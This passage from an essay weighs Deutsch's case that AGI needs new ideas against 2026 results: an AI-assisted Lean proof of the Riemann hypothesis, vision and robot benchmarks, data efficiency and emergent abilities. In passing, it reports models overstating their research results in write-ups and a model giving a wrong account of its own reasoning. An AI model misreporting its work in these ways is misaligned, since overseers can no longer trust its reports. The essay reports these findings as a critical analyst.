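One way around this is to put every hypothesis on the list. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning, does this by counting every possible computer program as a hypothesis and giving shorter programs more weight. The list then contains the right answer, but it is too long for anyone to go through. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs that are just 100 bits long. A learner still needs a way to reach the good guesses early. Deutsch makes a similar point when he calls the quest for understanding a search through a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively.

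If finding a new explanation is a search problem, trained models are not obviously incapable of it. An LLM can write sentences that nobody has written before. Deutsch could object that none of them is really new, because the model already assigned each one some probability. But by that standard Shakespeare's sonnets weren't new either, because they were already among the possible strings of letters. It is more useful to ask whether the model's guesses are good enough for some method of criticism to find the right ones among them.

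### Guessing with a checker

*Creative Blocks* separately argues that no one can specify an AGI by its outputs. Suppose programmers want a program that explains dark matter. If they list the acceptable explanations beforehand, a program that prints one of them has not created a new explanation, because the programmers had already thought of it.

That is true of a list, but a specification doesn't have to be a list. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A program can check any proposed answer by multiplying, even if its author doesn't know that the answer is 83 × 97. Mathematical proofs can be checked in a similar way. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones, without needing a stored copy of the proof for comparison.

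A checker makes even a poor guesser useful. If each attempt has a probability *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and over 99% after 5,000. Checking each step helps far more than adding attempts. If a proof has ten steps and the model has a 1% chance of guessing each one, its chance of guessing the whole proof at once is 1 in 10²⁰. If it checks each step before trying the next, it needs about 100 attempts per step, or 1,000 in all. This process is a mechanical version of human thought as Deutsch describes it, with conjecture interleaved with criticism. The calculation applies only if someone has already divided the problem into the right ten steps, which is often the hard part.

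Deutsch's remaining objection is that a thinker's search has no predetermined goal, since goals are ideas too, and the thinker invents and revises them along the way. He also says that explanations have no fixed criterion of truth. Mathematical proofs do have one, so mathematics is the easiest field for a machine that guesses and checks, and the field least like the kind of thinking he has in mind.

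### What Alpöge guided and what Claude did

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. A smooth formula estimates how many primes lie below a number *x*, and the hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the error is at most about √*x* × ln *x*. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and the formula overestimates that count by only 38,263. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because solving them seems to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields.

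On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. The communities had confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the steps.

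*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge described the division of labor. The proof derives from an argument Sergei Stepanov used to settle a counterpart of the problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits the number of points of a given kind by constructing a polynomial that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so if each zero counts five times, in the way that *x* = 2 counts twice for (*x* − 2)², there can be at most 20 different points. The standard test for a repeated zero is to take a derivative, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was hard to see what could replace this step.

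According to Alpöge, he and Claude combined two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, then found the right analogous situation in the real problem. This led them to consider long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, with each lift playing the role of one repetition of a zero. Claude proposed using about √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*. Alpöge thought this one line would astonish fellow mathematicians. He counted tens of such moments and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

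Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and the division of credit rests on his word. Still, his account is specific, and in it Claude contributed at least some of the ideas but did not work alone. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic had published an attempt by Claude at the same problem in August, and judges AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The model, Alpöge's guidance or both may have changed by November.

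The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but cautioned against reading too much into it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argued that the AI could not have done it alone, that AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it, and that the work depended on Lean and on a library of two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. He compared it to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to little else.

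The point about guidance is fair for this proof but weaker for others. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on more than 370 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) puts the number of problems the model received at about 4,000, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes, in a digest of press reports, that most of the results came from a single prompt. People chose the problems, but nobody guided the model through each one as Alpöge did for this proof. The range of problems also makes Deep Blue a poor comparison.

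### Proving and conjecturing

On December 2, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. A team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano produced the proof, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026). The conjecture is a good example of what Deutsch means by a guess.

Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way. This fails in some larger number systems. Among numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. The class group measures how badly unique factorization fails in a system. In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra noticed in tables of class groups that some kinds turned up much more often than others. They guessed that, for one large family of number systems,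 a group's frequency is inversely proportional to the number of its symmetries. Two groups have nine elements, one with 6 symmetries and the other with 48, so on this guess the first should turn up eight times as often in the relevant part of the class group.

Cohen and Lenstra had to think of symmetries themselves, because nothing about symmetries was in the tables, and that one idea explained a whole set of odd frequencies. Forty years later, the AI agents proved a case of the pair's conjecture. Riemann's hypothesis was also guessed by a human and later proved with the help of a machine.

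Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, heard this objection at a party within a week of the Riemann proof. A fellow researcher told him that AI lacks real creativity because no AI has come up with a question on a par with Riemann's. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, treats this as a frantic moving of the goalposts. It is an odd standard for creativity, since almost every mathematician who ever lived would fail it. But Deutsch set out his view well before the proof. He wrote in 2019, when no LLM could prove much, that choosing and revising objectives is the heart of thinking. A fairer test would be whether AI systems can pose ordinary research questions that mathematicians find worth working on.

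### Whether a proof explains anything

Another response to the Riemann proof is that it isn't an explanation, because nobody understands it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something that people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. By that definition, the 17 million lines of Lean are not a proof.

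The definition captures something mathematicians care about, but it is a poor test of the machine because the result depends on how much of the proof its readers have understood. Within two days of the announcement, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein says that the guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen unproved statements in classical terms, so it is far from finished. By November 25 there was also a 76,000-line version of the Lean proof, less than half a percent of the original length. If mathematicians learn why the theorem is true by studying this argument, the argument will have contained the explanation before they understood it.

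The chain of √*X* theta lifts looks like a new technique or concept, although Marcus wrote two days after the announcement that he had heard of none in the proof. Alpöge described the chain and added in parentheses, "And yet, what else could it be?" This is close to Deutsch's own criterion, since the idea surprised an expert who, once he had seen it, could not think how to change it. It is evidence against the claim that trained models can only choose among guesses that people have already made, though one such idea, on one person's testimony, doesn't show that Claude is a universal explainer.

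Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. That may be right about proving theorems, but whether it is right about thinking in general depends on how much of the success came from a perfect checker.

### Where checking is expensive

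Two studies from 2026 tested AI systems on research that Lean cannot check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

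This is more awkward for believers in guess-and-check than it first appears, because a training method can be checked by training a model with it and measuring the result. The trouble may be that each check is expensive. If an experiment costs $50, a budget of $5,000 covers 100 guesses, and if one guess in a thousand is good, the chance of finding a good one is about 10%. A mathematician's model can check far more guesses for the same money. But people also work with few experiments, and a person invented the method. On this reading, people's advantage is that they make better guesses before testing them, which is roughly what Deutsch means by creativity.

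Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and authors may be hard on rival answers to their own questions. But together with the overstated write-ups in Epoch's test, the rejections suggest that agents are weak at criticizing their own work. Lean rejects a bad step however confidently a model presents it, but without Lean the model has to find the flaws itself.

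Training could improve this only if developers can tell good criticism from bad, which in science can take a very long time. The Dwarkesh Podcast's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, covers how checking a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. In 1543, Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the sun, but astronomers didn't measure the resulting yearly shift in a star's position until 1838. Training would be impractical if it took that long to determine the reward.

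None of this establishes that the models' shortfall is a difference in kind, not just degree. Epoch's score of 15% is a partial success on a continuous scale, and neither study tested the unreleased models that produced the year's best mathematics.

### Whether AGI needs a philosopher

Deutsch concludes that nobody can build an AGI without first understanding how people create explanations. This assumes that designers can't produce an ability they don't understand. But evolution produced thought in our ancestors without understanding it, and Deutsch himself calls this the only known case of thought starting anywhere.

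In the 2019 chapter he considers repeating the process by evolving ape-like AIs in a virtual world until they begin to think. He doesn't call this impossible, but he writes that if it succeeded, it would be the most immoral experiment in history because of the suffering it would cause along the way. In *Creative Blocks* he had dismissed artificial evolution because someone must judge which programs are closer to thinking, and only a thinker can do that. But biological evolution had no such judge, and AI developers do have thinkers available, since they hire people to rate chatbots' answers and train the chatbots on the ratings.

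Deutsch anticipated this too, imagining a huge online project in which an AI hones its abilities in conversation with human judges. He saw no reason to expect a program that fools a judge for longer to be closer to being a person. He has a point, since a system trained on ratings may only learn to please. But this shows only that such training might not lead to AGI. To show that it can't, he would need to say what prevents it, and the best candidate is the fixed objective.

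He is wrong to generalize from chess engines. He observes that every improvement in them came from focusing the program more narrowly on promising lines of play, whereas an AGI could decide to stop playing or invent a new game. LLM training also has a fixed objective, but it has produced systems that can do a wider range of things than their predecessors, and a chatbot will readily invent a chess variant if asked. We do not yet know whether one would ever do so because it found chess dull.

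### What would settle the matter

On September 24, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was on stage in Berlin when the host surprised him by bringing in Deutsch by video from Oxford, according to telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*. Altman asked Deutsch whether he would be convinced a model was AGI if a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of reconciling gravity with quantum physics, and could explain its work. In the version printed in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, the model "could tell you its story of how it did it", including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on that one. Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes", as quoted in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Headlines left out the explanation and reduced the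 exchange to the claim that a model which solves quantum gravity would be AGI.

Although Deutsch denies that anyone can test for AGI as they would test software, he accepted this case as convincing evidence. According to The Decoder, he said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" rather than turning prompts into output. The Riemann proof partly meets that standard. It solves a problem of the right difficulty, but Alpöge picked the problem and told the story.

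A story is also easy to fake or get wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a wrong account of how it did addition. A model trained on enough scientific memoirs could produce a moving account of its struggle with quantum gravity even if no struggle had taken place. Investigators would need to compare the story with a record of what the model had tried, in what order, and what made it change its approach.

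The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that uses a past discovery, so nobody has to wait for a new one. Researchers would train a model only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

Mercury shows why this is a good choice. The long axis of its orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, by 43 seconds of arc per century, and astronomers had known of the discrepancy since the 19th century. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that one could remove it by adjusting Newton's law. If gravity weakens with distance as 1/*r*^(2 + *δ*), the axis turns by an extra angle of about

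π*δ* radians per orbit.

Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so setting *δ* to 0.00000016 gives the right answer. But Hall chose that number because it gave the right answer, and he would have chosen a different one to fit a different discrepancy. The Moon's motion later ruled out his proposal. General relativity gives 43 seconds without an adjustable number, and it also predicts that the sun bends starlight by about 1.75 seconds, which nobody had yet measured. A model that fits curves would probably find something like Hall's exponent. A model that reached Einstein's theory would have produced an explanation that was in none of its data, and I can't think of any sense in which that would be "choosing among existing guesses".

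A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1912 than current models train on, so the model might fail because it had too little training data. A success could also mislead if modern text, such as a footnote, had slipped into the training data, or if the question gave away most of the answer, as asking for a theory in which mass curves space and time would. Running the test with many cut-off dates and many discoveries would reduce these problems. To meet Deutsch's standard, the experimenters would have to give the model the physics of 1911 and let it identify what needed explaining.

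## Perception, physical skill and learning from little experience

Deutsch said the missing ability was creating new theories, which few people ever attempt, but in the Kode Vicious column it was passing the salt, which most four-year-olds can do. On this version of premise 2, statistical systems lack human perception and physical skill, and perhaps also the human ability to learn from very little experience.

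The roboticist Hans Moravec described the pattern behind this view in *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, he wrote, but it was difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when ...". People now call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made people so good at both that they don't notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is much newer, so people are still bad at it and find it hard.

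Another explanation is that people write down what they find difficult. Libraries are full of proofs but contain almost nothing about how firmly to hold a tomato, so a system trained on human records will learn more about proofs. Both explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different forecasts. Machines may need a new idea if they lack something that evolution took ages to find, whereas if they lack records, making the records should shrink the gap.

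The paradox also comes partly from what people find interesting. Telling day from night in a photograph is easy for people and machines, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both, but nobody finds either fact surprising. The same bias affects many tests of machine vision, because their designers look for questions that people find easy and models get wrong.

### Counting coffee mugs

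In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people would find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They started with questions that at least one of five slightly older models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and built a family of four similar questions around each.

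The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants of a question. Part of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbols. This would make sense if the mistake usually comes before the reasoning starts. If a model miscounts the objects in an image, reasoning longer from the wrong count helps little.

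Other tests produce much lower scores. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 2,876 questions that three people had all answered correctly, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. The best model solved 65.6%, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions, even though one right answer in three tries counted as solving a question. But the researchers had removed the questions that models could already answer reliably, so the result shows that such failures are still easy to find but doesn't measure how often models fail at ordinary seeing.

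*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) compared models with children and adults on visual puzzles that need little language. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while adults scored 94.1%. In a pilot study, six-year-olds beat the model by about 20 points. On puzzles that involved following lines through a tangle, Gemini scored 13% and adults 90%.

The most useful test for judging whether the gap is closing is one that Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, because they gave the same 522 tasks to successive versions of several models. The tasks ask about things a picture or video implies without showing them, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. People scored 93.1%. These are the scores for four series of models, all released within about a year:

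| Series | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Sol | GPT-5.6: 30.0% | GPT-6.1: 46.6% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus | 4.8: 23.5% | 5.5: 44.6% |
| Google, Gemini Flash | 3.5: 32.6% | 3.8: 41.6% |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 1.2: 24.5% | 1.3: 37.4% |

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 53.6%, but OpenAI's small Luna model did not improve from version 5.6 to version 6. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failures by cause and attributed 53% to misreading what was in the picture, 41% to missing what it implied, and only 5% to faulty reasoning.

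The later versions are still LLMs that take in pictures as well as text, and they quickly closed a good part of the gap to human scores, so the remaining gap in vision looks like a difference of degree. The trend doesn't guarantee that current methods will reach 93%, since Stuart Dreyfus's monkey also made steady progress up its tree. But nobody has yet identified a kind of visual question on which scores don't improve.

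### Passing the salt in a strange kitchen

A robot in a home has to act on what it sees, even when the things around it are new to it. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which describes the company's household robot system, calls this the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain found that robots could fold laundry and tidy up fairly reliably in new homes, but that hardly anyone had shown robots doing other chores outside the place where they had learned them. No robot had attempted a complete recipe. Robots also typically took three to ten times as long as people, though speed matters less when the owner is out.

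The most informative test since then took place in September 2026. The robotics company Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoid robots that had never been there. Helix 2.5, the neural network controlling them, had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. Tencent's technology news desk (腾讯科技) describes the rules in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Tidying counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any trial in which a person had to step in for safety counted as a failure. Figure had trained the network on the same three chores, but in other places and with other objects.

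Figure's robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Figure also tested a network with the same design and training on the chores, but without earlier training on Index, its huge collection of recordings of people doing things. That network succeeded 9% of the time. Both networks used the same learning algorithm, so the improvement came from data. This is direct evidence against premise 3 for household skills, and it favors the view that robots have lagged behind chatbots largely because nobody had recorded enough of what people do with their hands.

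The 56% success rate is for long chores. A robot with a 56% chance of tidying all 14 toys correctly would put away each one correctly about 96% of the time, if its failures were independent (0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56). Passing the salt takes only one pickup and a handover. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that in June a robot in a model apartment in Wuhan heated some fried chicken and served it in under eight minutes. The best robots of 2026 could therefore probably pass the salt in an unfamiliar kitchen more often than not, though slowly. This is an inference, because none of these tests had a robot hand something to a person at a crowded table.

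There are also many physical tasks that robots still can't do. In *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tests, four robot systems almost never managed to plug in a charger or turn a screw. One system's success rate on a range of tabletop tasks fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when conditions differed from those in training.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in writing and then as the controllers of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but when controlling the robot, the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers chose situations likely to produce failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. They found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings, which is again a failure of perception more than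 of values.

The same article reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did not build for robots, has beaten the best specialized robot models at handling objects. This would be surprising if physical skill needed a wholly different mechanism from the one that learns text and pictures.

### Twenty thousand years of driving

Self-driving cars show what machine perception can do at scale. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

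On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred the cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones, and one had tried to get past a traffic break, in which police cars hold back all the traffic behind them. Waymo then suspended freeway rides for the second time that year. The suspension covered all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

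These facts are compatible because injury crashes mostly happen in ordinary traffic, where a machine has a large advantage because it doesn't get tired or distracted by a phone. Traffic breaks are rare. The car that tried to pass the police had presumably detected their vehicles but did not recognize what they were doing. A person who has never seen a traffic break can usually work out what is happening because they know what police do.

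An average American drives about 13,500 miles a year, so 270 million miles equals about 20,000 years of driving. Another 20,000 years of ordinary trips would contain few scenes like this one. But the missing knowledge can also come from sources other than driving. Any current chatbot can explain a traffic break, and in 2024 Waymo's researchers described an experimental driving model that they built on Google's Gemini, partly to use that kind of general knowledge. It is too early to say whether the gap on unusual scenes is shrinking. Two halts in a year are a bad sign, but Waymo only began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

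### A child's words and a model's

The comparison between 20,000 years of driving and the few dozen hours in which a teenager learns to drive raises a more general objection, that current methods need far too much experience. The figures for language are the most striking. Alex Warstadt and colleagues run BabyLM, a contest to train language models on about as much text as a child hears. Their *Call for Papers* (2023) estimates that children are exposed to 2 million to 7 million words a year, or 24 million to 84 million by the age of 12.

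According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11.7 trillion words. This is at least 140,000 times as many as a 12-year-old has heard, assuming children hear no more than 7 million words a year.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because Llama 3 also learned chemistry, contract law and several programming languages, which children don't learn from everyday conversation. The BabyLM contest allows a fairer one by limiting the amount of training text. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning entries, trained on no more than 100 million words, did better on the contest's tests of grammar and language understanding than models trained on trillions of words. The winners were modified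 transformers that trained on the same text many times, and they were still not good at conversation. But the result suggests that learning grammar alone does not require more text than a human encounters.

Yann LeCun has argued that the comparison of words leaves out most of what a child takes in. By the age of four, he reckoned in 2024, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with some 2 million optic nerve fibers each carrying about 10 bytes a second:

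16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes.

That is about 50 times the text used to train a large LLM. The comparison is a useful correction, but blind children also learn to talk and reason, so sight can't be the main reason that children need so few words. In 2024, BabyLM added a category for models trained on both pictures and text, and none of its entries beat the organizers' baseline.

There is some evidence that ordinary networks can learn from a child's-eye view. In *Grounded Language Acquisition through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech, about 1% of one child's waking hours, recorded by a camera the child wore at times between the ages of six months and two years. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.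 This test measures only a small part of what a two-year-old can do with an object such as a ball.

### What the genome can hold

A common reply is that a child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so the fair comparison for an LLM's training is that evolution plus a childhood. Evolution can supply skills directly. A foal, for example, walks within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error.

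The size of the genome limits how much evolution can have passed on in this way. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries two bits and the whole genome holds about 775 megabytes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared this with the brain's wiring in *A Critique of Pure Learning and What Artificial Neural Networks Can Learn from Animal Brains* (2019). With 100 billion neurons, naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is a little over 100 billion. If each neuron has 1,000 connections, a full wiring list would need

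10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. So evolution can't have handed down anything like the trained parameters of an LLM.

Zador thinks most animal behavior is innate, and that the genome stores rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. A one-line instruction to connect each cell to its neighbors can wire up billions of cells. Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues (2024), including Zador, tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding Innate Ability through a Genomic Bottleneck*. They trained a small network to generate the weights of a much larger one, and found that the larger network could perform well before any training of its own, even when the small network held far less information than the larger one.

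A small genetic inheritance can therefore greatly reduce how much a child has to learn, but only if it consists of general rules, such as a tendency to attend to voices or a better way of learning from each example. This weakens the reply from evolution as support for the view that current methods are enough. If children mainly inherit a better learning rule, that rule may be the new idea that Hard AI needs according to the first conclusion. The rule would also have to be fairly compact, because the genome's 775 megabytes must also hold the instructions for the rest of the body.

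Training might find such a rule without anyone designing it, as evolution did. Lake and Baroni's network, for example, learned from practice how to pick up invented words from a few examples. In Google's report *Gemini 1.5* (2024), researchers gave the model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues found that almost all the benefit in such tests comes from the example sentences and little from the grammar explanations. That is less impressive than learning from a textbook, but the models still learned from a few thousand examples at most.

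The person who studied Kalamang will also remember some of it next month, whereas Gemini kept nothing once the text was gone from its input, because its parameters did not change. To make a model retain something, developers usually have to train it further, which again takes a lot of data. The amount of training data has also grown. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Meta used about 50 times as many four years later. The data for Figure's robots is growing too. 腾讯科技 reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or some 50,000 hours a day, which is more time than a child spends awake in its first ten years.

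Learning lasting skills from little experience is thus a better candidate for a difference in kind than vision or household skill, where the same methods have brought quick gains. The question isn't settled, because developers with trillions of words available have had little reason to train models on less. If a model of the present type could hold a conversation like a 12-year-old after reading only as many words as a 12-year-old has heard, that would be strong evidence for a difference of degree. The entries in BabyLM's first two rounds fell far short of that.

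## Sudden jumps in the abilities of trained models

For years developers have trained bigger networks of similar design on more text, which is much what premise 3 describes. If a large model can do something that its smaller relatives could not do at all, then a difference in degree has produced a difference in kind, at least in the sense that the model's behavior has crossed a threshold. For forecasting, it matters more whether anyone could have predicted the new ability from the smaller models.

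### Abilities that smaller models lacked

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) list more than twenty abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack. They call such abilities emergent and infer that nobody could predict them by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions and subtractions right, but performance jumped at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

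In a test called Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the cause might be the network's design or its training task, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which reads in one direction, as GPT-3 does. The 62-billion-parameter version also failed, but the 540-billion-parameter version, trained with about ten times as much computing power, scored above chance.

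A flat line by itself is poor evidence that a method has reached its limit. GPT-3's developers had seen one and suspected that the method was at fault, which is how people often argue for premise 3, but more of the same method was enough to bring scores above chance. Scoring above chance is still far from understanding words as people do, and Wei and colleagues stress that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data can lower it.

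### Jumps that come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. If *p* is the chance of getting each step right, the chance of completing the task is *p*²⁰.

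| Success per step | Average mistakes in 20 steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Counting a model's mistakes shows steady improvement, while checking only its final answers shows almost no improvement at first and then a leap. A small test makes the leap look sharper, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

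Multiple-choice grading can also make a small improvement look like a sudden jump. If a model raises its probability for the right answer to a yes-or-no question from 0.49 to 0.51, its grade goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which is the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the original scoring but generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That percentage would be weaker evidence if those rules were also the most common,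 but the arithmetic experiments don't depend on it.

To predict such a jump, a forecaster needs to know how success per step is changing, how many steps the task takes and whether the model catches its own mistakes. A model that gets 90% of steps right and corrects half its errors has an effective success rate of 95% per step, which triples its success on the whole task. If researchers can't score the steps separately, they can measure very small success rates instead. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one such method, PassUntil, which scores small models finely enough to predict a large model's chance of solving a problem. It lets a model keep trying until it passes, so a success rate of one in 10,000 is not recorded as zero.

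Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reported the research under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which overstates the result. The argument shows that a quantity that changes smoothly can lie behind one that jumps, but the forecaster still has to find the smooth quantity and know what value of it the task requires. The quantity that jumps may also be the one people care about. For example, a customer can't use a 20-line program if a bug in one line stops it from running.

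Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models on MMLU and a common-sense test by the probability each model gave to the right answer, and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise.

### A network that stops memorizing

The clearest example of a real change behind a jump is a phenomenon called grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. In arithmetic modulo 113, for instance, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. Each number was given to the network as a separate symbol, and nothing in the symbols indicated that 5 comes after 4.

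In one run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of those answers right within 1,000 training steps, but showed very little sign of being able to fill in the other half until about 100,000 steps. By about a million steps it could fill in almost all of it. The number of steps needed depended heavily on the amount of data. On a related task, when training used 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data increased the time the network took to learn to fill in the rest by 40% to 50%. Removing five points would therefore make that time five to eight times as long.

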